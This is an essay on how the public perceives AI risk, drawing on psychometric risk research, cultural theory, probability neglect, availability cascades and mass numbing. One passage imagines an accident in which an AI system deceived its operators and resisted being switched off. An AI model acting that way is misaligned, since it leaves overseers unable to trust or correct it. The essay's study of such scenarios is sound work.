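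This result, like Griffiths's separate factor for control and choice, makes the larger dread dimension of 2013 seem less certain. Hazards that people cannot control are often also deadly, but when people rate the same hazard, those who feel powerless don't necessarily expect more deaths than the others do. A worker whose employer makes her use AI could rate it as involuntary and uncontrollable without thinking it will kill anybody.

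### Why averages fit so well

Most of the impressive percentages above describe averages over many participants. Averaging makes any prediction look better, and one can calculate by how much.

Suppose each rating is the hazard's true average plus a deviation particular to the rater. If the true averages have a variance of 1 across hazards and the deviations have a variance of 9, the total variance of single ratings is 1 + 9 = 10. A predictor that gives every hazard's true average exactly would explain 1 of that 10, or 10%.

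If researchers average the ratings of n people for each hazard, and the deviations are independent, the variance of the deviations shrinks to 9/n. The share that the predictor explains becomes

1 / (1 + 9/n)

With 10 raters the share explained is 53%, and with 100 raters it is 1 / 1.09, or about 92%. The predictor is the same in every case, and it still leaves nine tenths of the variation between single ratings unexplained. A reader who sees only the 92% could easily conclude that it describes how individual people judge risk.

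Some of that variation comes from carelessness, which researchers are right to average away, but some of it is real disagreement. For *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) interviewed residents of Norfolk, England, about 13 hazards. Of those interviewed, 41 considered the risk of accidents at home voluntary and 38 considered it involuntary. The average rating for involuntariness was 3.0 on a five-point scale, which could be mistaken for general indifference.

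Marris and colleagues analysed 131 residents' ratings of 13 hazards in two ways. They first correlated the average ratings of the hazards, as earlier researchers had done, and then correlated the individual residents' ratings for each hazard separately.

| Ratings compared | Correlation between averages | Range of correlations within single hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Dread and how unacceptable the risk is | 0.95 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
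| Unfairness and how unacceptable the risk is | 0.78 | 0.02 to 0.23 |
| Lack of knowledge among those exposed and expected injuries | −0.91 | −0.19 to 0.10 |

Dread mattered in both analyses, though far less for individuals, and the strong relationship between lack of knowledge and injuries vanished. Focus groups suggested that this was because people understood the question about knowledge in at least three ways. Some thought that what you don't know about doesn't worry you. Some felt that not knowing left them with less choice. Others believed that companies and governments were deliberately hiding the dangers. The same people could hold all of these views at once, and a single rating of how "unknown" AI is would also mix them.

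Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages, known as the ecological fallacy, can mislead. For example, Anna might rate bicycles 1 for dread and 2 for risk, and nuclear power 6 for dread and 5 for risk. Ben might rate bicycles 2 for dread and 1 for risk, and nuclear power 5 for dread and 6 for risk. On average, both dread and risk rise from 1.5 for bicycles to 5.5 for nuclear power, so the two seem perfectly correlated. Yet for each hazard, the person who reports more dread sees less risk.

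Averaging can also hide a relationship. In the 2013 data, a hazard's average risk rating was unrelated to its average benefit rating. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey had every participant rate both risk and benefit, and found a very strong inverse relationship in the individual ratings.

Comparing the two analyses from Norfolk slightly exaggerates the effect of averaging, because the second also switches from comparing hazards to comparing people. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) separated the two changes using survey data from Santiago, Chile. The scales explained less when the researchers stopped averaging, and less again, by about the same amount, when they compared people instead of hazards. So part of the drop in explanatory power comes from asking a different question, not from an error in the original research.

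### Sjöberg's criticisms and the replies

Lennart Sjöberg has made the most sustained case against the psychometric paradigm. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he wrote that it explains about 20% of the variance among individuals, compared with the 60% or more that its founders reported for averages. The Norfolk data are roughly consistent with his figure. All nine characteristics together explained a mean of 24% of the variance in how risky individuals considered each of the 13 hazards, with a range from 6% for war to 41% for food colouring.

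The figure is fair, but as the calculation above shows, even perfect knowledge of the averages can explain only 10% of the variation in single ratings if people disagree enough. A low percentage for individuals is a good reason not to use the map to predict their ratings, but it doesn't show whether the map ranks hazards correctly.

Sjöberg also argued, in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), that the many successful replications show little because nearly all of them repeat the same misleading method. This objection only partly applies to the Basel data. Different people rated the risk and the characteristics, so the relationship can't come from individuals giving similar answers to every question on a form. Word associations also predicted perceived risk almost as well, without any rating scales for the characteristics. But the Basel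 researchers still used nine traditional scales and averaged the answers, so the objection stands on those points.

Sjöberg also thinks the scales leave out an important factor, the belief that a technology tampers with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000) reported two studies, one on nuclear waste and one on a disaster like Chernobyl. This belief predicted perceived risk much better than the traditional dimensions did, and they added little or nothing once it was included. Both studies concerned nuclear energy, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to software. Sjöberg also considers novelty a weak influence on perceived risk in general, which fits the doubtful performance of the unknown dimension in the larger studies.

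The objection with the widest consequences is Sjöberg's view that people probably dread a hazard because they have concluded that it is very dangerous. Researchers often write as if the dread came first and made the hazard seem risky. Correlations can't decide between these accounts, however many hazards or participants a study has. If someone is convinced by an argument that advanced AI could kill everyone, and dreads AI as a result, her dread and her risk rating will both be high even though the dread has not distorted her judgement. To show that dread raises perceived risk, an experiment would have to increase people's dread without giving them any new reason to think the hazard dangerous. Until then, a high dread score for AI is weak evidence that the public exaggerates the risk.

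*Participant-focused analysis* (2008) defends the paradigm by arguing that the classic factors tell us more about individuals than critics had thought, and that two of them, catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure, may also account for differences between people. Other defenders give the map a narrower role, which is easier to justify. Visschers and Siegrist (2018), for example, describe it as an explanation of why people perceive some risks differently from other risks, and use perceived benefits, trust, knowledge, feelings, values and fairness to explain how one person perceives a particular risk.

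### Cultural theory and trust

Cultural theory starts with the differences between people that averaging removes. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people worry about dangers that threaten their preferred form of society. The theory distinguishes four outlooks. Hierarchists value order and trust established authority, egalitarians distrust concentrated power, individualists resent interference with free bargaining, and fatalists feel they have no influence over the rules.

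Marris and colleagues tested this on the same Norfolk residents. They made 25 predictions in advance, and 18 came true. Egalitarians were more worried than others about nuclear power and damage to the ozone layer, and hierarchists were more worried about mugging and terrorism. Individualists were relatively unconcerned about environmental threats. But the four outlooks explained at most 12% of the variance in how risky people considered a hazard, well below the best results for the nine scales. Most residents also had a mixture of outlooks, and only 14% clearly belonged to one.

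Sjöberg regards such percentages as grounds for dismissing the theory. Marris and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair. Asking whether a hazard is dreaded or deadly is almost the same as asking whether it is risky, so the answers are bound to agree. The questions about outlook covered topics like taxes, discipline and family traditions, and did not mention technology or danger. It is therefore more surprising that they predicted anything about nuclear power than that dread did. This seems right, but it defends the theory as an explanation and does not make it a good predictor. In *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?* (2002), Sjöberg complained that researchers on both sides kept drawing optimistic conclusions from equally low percentages.

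Cultural theory suggests that the public may not have one reaction to AI. An egalitarian may object to a few companies controlling a powerful technology, while an individualist may be more afraid of the government regulating it. Their ratings could average out to a moderate concern that neither feels.

The other main rival explanation is that people worry less about a technology when they trust its managers. Slovic and others proposed in the early 1990s that trust was the missing factor. By Sjöberg's account, most studies find that trust explains only about 10% of the variance in perceived risk. One study found a much stronger relationship, but it measured trust and risk with similarly worded statements, which Sjöberg thinks inflated the result.

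Sjöberg considers trust in science more important than trust in experts or organisations. During disputes over nuclear waste in two small Swedish towns, some residents who opposed a repository did not distrust the industry or the authorities. He suspected that they doubted whether anyone knew enough, and his later surveys supported the idea. The same distinction could matter for AI. A person may believe that a company's engineers are honest and careful, yet still fear their systems because the engineers cannot fully explain how those systems work. Greater openness from the company might strengthen that fear.

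### Predicting a population and predicting a person

The evidence supports using the map to predict roughly where a population will rank AI among other hazards. The map is much less informative about any one person. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, suppose the true average for AI is two points higher than for bicycles. Averages over 100 raters would almost always put AI above bicycles. But if one randomly chosen person rated AI and another rated bicycles, AI would get the lower rating about one time in three, assuming the deviations are normally distributed.

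It is even harder to infer from the two dimensions what people want done about AI, partly because most questionnaires don't specify who is at risk. Sjöberg reports that people then seem to rate the risk to others. That rating is the better guide to whether people want the government to act on smoking and similar habits, but the risk they see to themselves is the better guide for technologies over which they feel little control. In a 1999 Swedish survey, people saw the risks of information technology, such as computer viruses and credit card fraud, mainly as a problem for others, apparently because they thought they could protect themselves. If people think of AI in the same way, an average rating could show high perceived risk even though few people feel personally threatened.

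## The argument that the public will overreact to AI

A high position on the map would mean that people consider AI very risky. It would not show that they are wrong, or that their opinion has any effect. The argument that the public will overreact to AI adds assumptions on both points, and has four premises:

1. AI ranks high on dread risk and unknown risk.
2. The public judges hazards that rank high there to be riskier than experts do, and demands strict regulation of them.
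3. The experts' judgement is the right yardstick, meaning the estimate of actual risk that shows whether a reaction is too strong or too weak.
4. Public alarm shapes policy.

If all four are true, governments will restrict AI more than its dangers justify. AI's position on the map is uncertain, because a loss of human control probably ranks high on both dimensions while everyday chatbots do not. The rest of the argument depends mainly on evidence about older hazards, especially nuclear power.

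### How laypeople and experts ranked nuclear power

For *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and his colleagues had four groups judge the risk of the 30 hazards from the 1978 questionnaire. The groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students, 25 business and professional people from a civic organisation called the Active Club, and 15 experts who assessed risks for a living. The table shows how some of the hazards ranked, with 1 as the riskiest.

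| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Non-nuclear electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The League members and students ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. This is the classic example of an expert–public gap, a difference between how experts and laypeople judge the same hazard. The Active Club's ranking was in between, so even in 1979 laypeople disagreed about nuclear power.

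Experts ranked X-rays, surgery and ordinary electricity as riskier than laypeople did. A ranking also can't show that laypeople see more danger overall, because every hazard that moves up the list pushes another down. The table supports the narrower claim that laypeople give more weight than experts do to hazards like nuclear power.

Slovic linked dread to demands for strict regulation, but the 2013 risk ratings barely predicted how much safer participants wanted each hazard to be. The same participants rated the more unknown hazards as less risky, so the case for expecting alarm about AI depends more on dread than on AI being new or poorly understood.

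### Accidents as signals

Novelty may matter more after something has gone wrong, when people can take an accident as a warning. Slovic called the strength of that warning the accident's signal value, and found that it was higher for hazards people saw as more dreaded and more unknown. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can alarm a whole country. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people already know roughly how dangerous trains are.

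Reacting strongly to such a signal can be rational. Suppose the nuclear industry expects one serious accident in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, and its critics expect one in every 500. A citizen thinks there is a 90% chance that the industry is right. A serious accident then happens within the first 400 reactor-years. The probability of at least one accident in that time is about 4% if the industry is right and 55% if the critics are. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the industry's favour fall from 9 to 1 to

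9 × 0.039 / 0.551 ≈ 0.64 to 1

Even if nobody was hurt, the citizen should now give the industry only a 39% chance of being right and expect an accident rate more than four times as high as before. A car crash would not change her opinion of driving in the same way, because the accident rate on the roads is well known. Informed people disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by much more than a factor of 20, so a serious incident could give many of them good reason to change their minds.

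An accident can also teach people that a hazard is less mysterious than they had thought. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, reported two small surveys, taken just before and just after the Chernobyl reactor accident. Participants dreaded nuclear power more after the accident, but also thought its risks were better known and less severe. Perhaps some had expected a reactor accident to be even deadlier.

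### Probability neglect

The citizen in the example pays close attention to probabilities, but Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that frightened people often show probability neglect. They react to how bad an outcome is and pay little attention to how likely it is. If people judge AI this way, a terrible but very improbable outcome could alarm them almost as much as a probable one.

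*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) starts from an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. Participants imagined a study in which they might lose $20 or receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. The probability had very little effect on what people would pay to avoid pain, but a large effect on what they would pay to avoid losing money.

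Zeckhauser and Sunstein tried something similar with a real policy question, the amount of arsenic in drinking water. They randomly divided 67 Harvard law students into four groups and asked the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Two of the groups also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs.

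| Cancer risk removed | Plain description: mean (median) | Vivid description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100), 20 students | $250 ($100), 13 students |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25), 19 students | $212 ($200), 15 students |

Removing a risk that is ten times larger should be worth about ten times as much. With the plain description, students would pay about four times as much on average to remove the larger risk, a statistically significant difference. With the vivid description, they would pay only 1.2 times as much, and the median was lower for the larger risk. An earlier version at the University of Chicago had a similar pattern. With the plain description, the median was $100 for the larger risk and $25 for the smaller one, and with the vivid description it was $100 for both.

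Dividing each payment by the risk gives the price students implicitly put on preventing one case of the gruesome cancer. That price is $250 / 0.00001, or $25 million, for the larger risk and about $212 million for the smaller one. Although someone might reasonably pay more to avoid an especially horrible disease, that can't explain the difference, because the disease is the same at both probabilities.

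The study has weaknesses besides its small groups. The payments were hypothetical, and the students had to choose from seven amounts, the highest being "$800 or more". A student who would pay $200 to remove the smaller risk could not offer $2,000 to remove the larger one. Each student also saw only one probability, and one in a million is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to. But the groups that read the plain description had the same difficulties and still distinguished between the risks much better.

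In their other experiment, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked 70 students from the same class how much they would have to be paid to accept an electric shock. The shock would go ahead if a student's price was below an amount the experimenters had set, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. For a shock right after class, the median price was $50 both for a certain shock and for a 1% chance of one. For a shock a year later, the median was $100 for a certain shock and $50 for a 1% chance. A few extreme answers made the average prices far higher. On average, students wanted about twice as much for a certain shock as for a 1% chance, a difference too small to be statistically significant in groups of this size.

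Someone who wants $50 to take a guaranteed shock should accept a 1% chance of it for about 50 cents. But part of the price may have been for the trouble of taking part, which was the same at both probabilities, and hardly anyone would bother for 50 cents. This could partly explain why the prices differed less than expected, though it probably doesn't explain a median as high as $50.

Not all attempts to repeat the underlying research have succeeded. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people were more likely to choose an emotionally attractive prize over cash when winning was uncertain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Many Labs 2, a large international project, tested this finding in 2018 and found a tiny effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small). The result weakens the general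 theory that strong feelings of any kind make people ignore probabilities, but it doesn't refute the findings on shocks and cancer, because the test used pleasant outcomes.

Anger may have a similar effect to fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite a 1998 study by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People responded differently to radon risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, but not to the same two risks from nuclear waste. Blaming somebody for the radiation increased concern almost as much as raising the risk 4,000-fold. If this applies to AI, people could react strongly even to a small risk because they blame particular companies for it.

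However, these experiments do not show that people overreact to every frightening risk. In the 2001 experiment, people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If $10 is a sensible price for avoiding the 99% chance, $7 is far too much for avoiding the 1% chance. But if $7 is sensible for the 1% chance, people should pay almost $700 to avoid the 99% chance. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that neglecting probabilities leads people to do too little about probable dangers. Probability neglect would therefore make the public overreact to an AI catastrophe only if the catastrophe is very unlikely.

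### How alarm spreads

Most people learn about AI from other people and the news. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explain how a minor risk can alarm a whole society. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, which makes it come to mind more easily and so seem more plausible to others, who repeat it in turn. Two processes usually drive it. In an informational cascade, people who know little adopt the apparent beliefs of others. In a reputational cascade, people go along with a belief, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they want approval.

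An informational cascade can mislead people even if everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose a waste site is safe, and each neighbour has a private clue about it that is correct two times out of three. The neighbours give their opinions in turn, going by their own clue if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two call the site dangerous, the third should agree even if her own clue points to safety, because it is outnumbered two to one. Later neighbours can't infer her clue from her agreement, so they are in the same position. The first two clues are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3, so at least one neighbourhood in nine would agree that a safe site is dangerous.

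Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste, and the town later built houses and a school there. In 1978 the local newspaper published alarming stories about the site. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised a petition, led the homeowners' association and once planned to take a child's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. People who questioned the frightening health data risked being accused of joining a cover-up. The government eventually paid for hundreds of families to move. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

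Gibbs was what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability entrepreneur, someone who tries to start or strengthen a cascade to advance a cause. They accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their examples of cascades include the American civil rights movement. Activists, companies and politicians can all be availability entrepreneurs, whether or not they are right. Someone who publicises AI risks may be one, but so may someone who publicises the benefits of AI or publicly dismisses the fears as absurd.

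In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) offer a broader explanation of why risks that experts consider minor often cause great public concern and economic damage. They argue that news of a hazard passes through many people and organisations, including scientists, journalists, activists and government agencies, who may strengthen or weaken the message. The public's response then has further effects. If people avoid a town after a chemical leak, house prices may fall, leading to lawsuits and more news about the leak.

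The same process can make people less concerned about a serious danger if experts play it down or journalists lose interest. Social amplification therefore helps explain how alarm about AI might grow after an incident, but gives no reason to expect alarm rather than indifference.

### Slovic and Sunstein on lay judgement

The psychologists who created the map found that the public judges risk by more than expected deaths, and also considers consent, fairness, control and the possibility of disaster. The League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than any other item on the list, but still ranked it as the riskiest. The psychologists did not call the public's alarm an overreaction. In 1987 Slovic wrote that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes, and that the public often has legitimate concerns that experts leave out.

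The claim that the public overreacts comes from Sunstein and others who think governments should rely mainly on the best estimates of harm. Sunstein doesn't think the public is always too fearful. In *Misfearing* (2006), he uses the title word for both fear of minor dangers and indifference to serious ones. He attributes both to bounded rationality, the limits on people's information, time and ability to reason. His usual remedy is to compare the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, so that officials must consider probabilities the public may have ignored.

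*Fear of Democracy* (2006), by Slovic and three colleagues, responds to Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. Drawing on cultural theory, they argue that people's judgements of risk express their values, an idea known as cultural cognition. On this view, a dispute about nuclear power is partly about who should have authority and how much industry should answer to the public. When experts treat it as a calculation about deaths and money, they leave out this disagreement over values. Slovic and his colleagues concede that fighting openly over values may be divisive, and they want procedures that make regulation both rational and respectful of different outlooks.

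Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality. People adopt the beliefs of those around them, and their moral commitments influence what they believe the facts are. He argued that a democratic government should respect people's values without acting on their mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that values influence experts' assessments too, and that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views as failures of reasoning.

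Sunstein has the better case on probability neglect, because no theory about the proper role of industry explains why removing a cancer risk should be worth about the same after the risk grows tenfold. Slovic is more convincing about nuclear power's place at the top of the list. Wanting to avoid an involuntary risk with a small chance of disaster is not a factual error, and an expert can't refute it by counting only average deaths.

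People may want strict rules for AI for either kind of reason. A woman who wants them because she saw a film and now expects a robot uprising next year may be making a mistake that evidence could correct. Her brother may want the same rules because he thinks a few companies should not be allowed to take such risks with everyone's future, and even a very low estimate of the danger might not change his mind. A survey that asks only whether they favour strict rules would record the same answer from both. Judging the public's views against those of experts is even harder for AI than for nuclear power, because AI experts disagree so widely.

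### From alarm to policy

Public alarm has sometimes changed policy quickly. Three days before it left office, the Clinton administration proposed cutting the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The Bush administration suspended the rule, then reversed itself after a public outcry. Alarm over Love Canal helped persuade Congress to pass the Superfund law of 1980, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. In polls at the time, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on such sites.

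These cases are less clear than they look. According to Kuran and Sunstein, the Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a waste law before Love Canal became national news, so the alarm strengthened a policy officials already wanted. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the Three Mile Island accident for a 30-year halt in the construction of new American reactors, although a presidential commission expected it to cause less than one case of cancer. They add that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly averted reactor disaster, had come out the same month. But American utilities had ordered few reactors since the mid-1970s because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, so the accident probably worsened a slump that had already begun.

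Examples of this kind are also a biased sample. Waste dumps and shark attacks became well known because people reacted to them, and the many risks that caused no outcry are missing from the list. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say they do not mean to give a final verdict on what the government should have done in each case. They also admit that judging precautions after no disaster has happened may be hindsight bias.

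The link between AI warnings and political pressure looks weak so far. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI have increased public interest in regulating it, and asks why they have not mobilised people. People may still support regulation without doing anything to get it passed, but politicians have less reason to overreact to a fear that few voters act on. A serious accident could change this, as Love Canal did for chemical waste.

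### Who has made the argument about AI

No one appears to have published the full argument, from AI's position on the dread and unknown dimensions to the conclusion that the public will overreact, but several writers have made parts of it. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) compares AI with nuclear power. It cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for preventing progress in nuclear energy, nanotechnology and aviation, and warns that thinking about worst cases could do the same to AI. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, call fear of generative AI a "tech panic" and want policymakers to delay new rules for the technology until the "hysteria" has passed. An article in New Humanist names the investor Peter Thiel as one of the first to warn that fear could lead to harmful overregulation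 of AI, and notes that he has invested in AI companies.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the 1960s predictions of worldwide famine. That record is a reason to be sceptical of confident predictions of doom, but it leaves out the warnings that proved right, and it can't settle whether the predictions about AI are wrong.

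The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to the full argument, in a newspaper essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker compares the fear that AI will annihilate humanity with the panic over the Y2K bug, a fault that people expected to crash computers on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion to prevent it, yet many countries and small businesses that did nothing had no problems. He argues that people tend to overestimate catastrophic risks because frightening examples come easily to mind, bad news attracts more attention than good news, and commentators who predict disaster seem serious and responsible. He adds that people have a limited capacity for worry, and imaginary dangers distract them from real ones such as nuclear war.

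The argument is based on comparing the public's fear with the estimates of scientists and technologists. Pinker can't use that standard to show that the public is too fearful, because he criticises those experts too. Instead, he relies on his own reasons for thinking an AI catastrophe is unlikely. One is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Another is that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. If these reasons are wrong, the biases he describes do not make the fear excessive.

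Others defend precaution even when the danger is uncertain. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that AI is a prime case for the maximin rule, which tells policymakers to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein discusses the rule in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, using an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, it seems sensible to take the second option. Sunstein objects that real precautions usually cost much more than $50. He writes that eliminating the worst possible outcomes of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

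In that discussion Sunstein treats an AI catastrophe as a possible case of Knightian uncertainty, in which people can describe an outcome but cannot assign it a probability. He does not accuse the public of overreacting to AI. The uncertainty would make his earlier diagnosis of neglecting probability hard to apply, because the law students who offered too much to remove a one-in-a-million cancer risk had been given the correct probability, while people who worry about losing control of AI have no agreed estimate.

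## The argument that the public will neglect an AI catastrophe

Uncertainty about an AI catastrophe could also lead people to do nothing about it. Neglect theory is a convenient name for arguments that people and governments respond too little to catastrophes that are rare or have never happened. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, developed one version in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The American judge Richard Posner had made a similar case in *Catastrophe* (2004), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, added more psychological reasons in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008).

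Wiener's title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each have reason to overuse it until they ruin it. In a 2005 review of Posner's book, Wiener pointed out that people usually get some warning that such a resource is running out. As fish become scarcer and more expensive, communities can learn to set limits. A rare catastrophe may come without warning and leave no time to learn.

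Wiener attributes this neglect to three causes. People judge likelihood by the examples they remember, and an unprecedented catastrophe has none. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, which Wiener calls mass numbing. Penalties deter little when the damage would be too great for anyone to pay for, or when nobody may be left to impose them. Any one of these causes could lead to too little precaution on its own.

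### Experts more worried than the public

Laypeople worried more than experts did about nuclear power. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which hosted a lecture on the argument, Wiener holds that the public worries more than experts do about familiar and vivid risks, but less about rare global catastrophes.

Asteroids show how the public could neglect a catastrophic risk. *The Big One* (2007), Edward Parson's review of Posner's book, puts the expected toll from asteroid impacts at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts. Astronomers can estimate this toll from orbits and craters, but other people remember only years in which asteroids killed nobody.

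AI has no such record, so experts have to rely on arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Yudkowsky's opinion changed as Wiener would predict. At first he expected AI to bring the largest benefits of any technology and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. After working through the problems in detail, he still expected great benefits but was much more worried.

One man's change of mind is weak evidence. People who choose to study human extinction were probably already more worried about it than most, while people who choose to build AI may have been less worried. Whether Wiener's prediction comes true could therefore depend on which group counts as experts.

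Greater concern among experts also doesn't prove that the public is wrong. Yudkowsky cites a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of including the right answer, but none of the ranges did, even though the engineers had real embankments to learn from.

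### Nothing to remember

Evidence for the availability heuristic goes well beyond catastrophes. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that people overestimated the causes of death that newspapers reported most. Their errors had correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 with the deaths reported in two newspapers.

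This complicates the application to AI. No AI catastrophe has happened, so journalists have no victims to report, but they can report warnings. If coverage makes a danger easy to recall, those warnings could make an AI catastrophe come to mind easily too. The 1970s studies dealt with real deaths, so they do not show whether warnings have this effect.

Yudkowsky also argues that experience of small disasters can make people less prepared for large ones, as with Kates's flood-plain residents. Later research found that dams and levees made people feel safe and take fewer precautions. Suppose a town has a flood every year that costs $1 million. If a levee reduces this to one flood every 50 years, but people build behind it and that flood costs $100 million, the average damage doubles to $2 million a year.

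Something similar could happen if developers prevented most everyday AI failures. Users would see fewer mistakes and trust AI with more important work, so the remaining failures could do far more harm.

A serious but limited AI accident might supply the missing example, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But people might instead assume that such an accident is the worst AI can do. Their reaction would probably depend largely on the cause. If investigators found that an AI system had deceived its operators and resisted being switched off, people would have reason to worry about losing control. But if the cause was an ordinary software fault that engineers fixed within a week, people might conclude that they can always repair AI after it fails.

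People may also draw too narrow a lesson from a disaster. Yudkowsky notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American aviation authority banned box-cutters from aircraft, but people did not learn the general lesson about preparing for unforeseen disasters. Similarly, if an AI system helped somebody make a poison, governments might restrict what AI may explain about chemistry and do nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

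Fiction already offers many examples of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films "as if they were documentaries", and compares this with anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 15 and 45% for those who saw 65. Yudkowsky expects a whole film to have an even greater effect, but this is a guess, since a film about killer robots does not give viewers a number to start from.

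According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), Posner warned that science fiction makes people less worried because the catastrophes in it often fail to happen. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), Baruch Fischhoff, who co-wrote the 1978 questionnaire, reads Posner as saying that people can picture these disasters well enough but struggle with their probability.

Some dangers also seem too strange to discuss seriously. Posner called this the "imagination cost" at a 2005 seminar held by Resources for the Future, an American research institute. His book covers AI briefly. Parson reports that it describes the human-enslaving machines of *The Matrix* at length, but sets superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific progress. That reason is much weaker now, more than two decades later.

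Parson objects more generally to Posner's psychology. People tend to ignore very small probabilities, but they tend to overestimate them when a risk is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded. Losing control of AI could be all three, so the lack of an example may be too weak a reason to expect public indifference.

### Experiments on mass numbing

Slovic and his colleagues call mass numbing "psychophysical numbing", because it resembles the way people perceive light and sound. Perceived brightness grows more slowly than the intensity of a light. Psychologists often describe such relationships with a power function:

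perceived size = k × (actual size)^β

Here k is a constant, and an exponent β below 1 means sensitivity declines. With β = 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues cite an experiment on wars in which β was 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times as many deaths would seem about twice as large, since 9^0.32 ≈ 2. (They write "about three times", which would require an exponent of about 0.5.) If the formula held for much larger disasters, the death of all 8 billion people would seem only about nine times as great as the death of 8 million. However, β rose to 0.99 when participants read the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, so numbing seems to depend a great deal on how the numbers are presented.

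Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues then ran three studies. In the first, 54 students imagined being an official in a small developing country and compared government programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would provide clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

Students compared each camp with a transport or employment programme, not with the other camp, on a scale from −6 to 6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one, a statistically significant but small difference. When the researchers then asked where it was better to save the lives, 44% chose the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the large camp.

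The second study asked 162 students about sending an aircraft with water-purification equipment that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. In a small camp, the aircraft would raise the share of clean-water needs met from 5% to 50%, or from 50% to 95%. In a large camp, it would raise the share by only two percentage points. Students considered the aid more beneficial when fewer people were at risk. In the third study, if a disease had more potential victims, participants said a treatment had to save many more lives to deserve the same funding.

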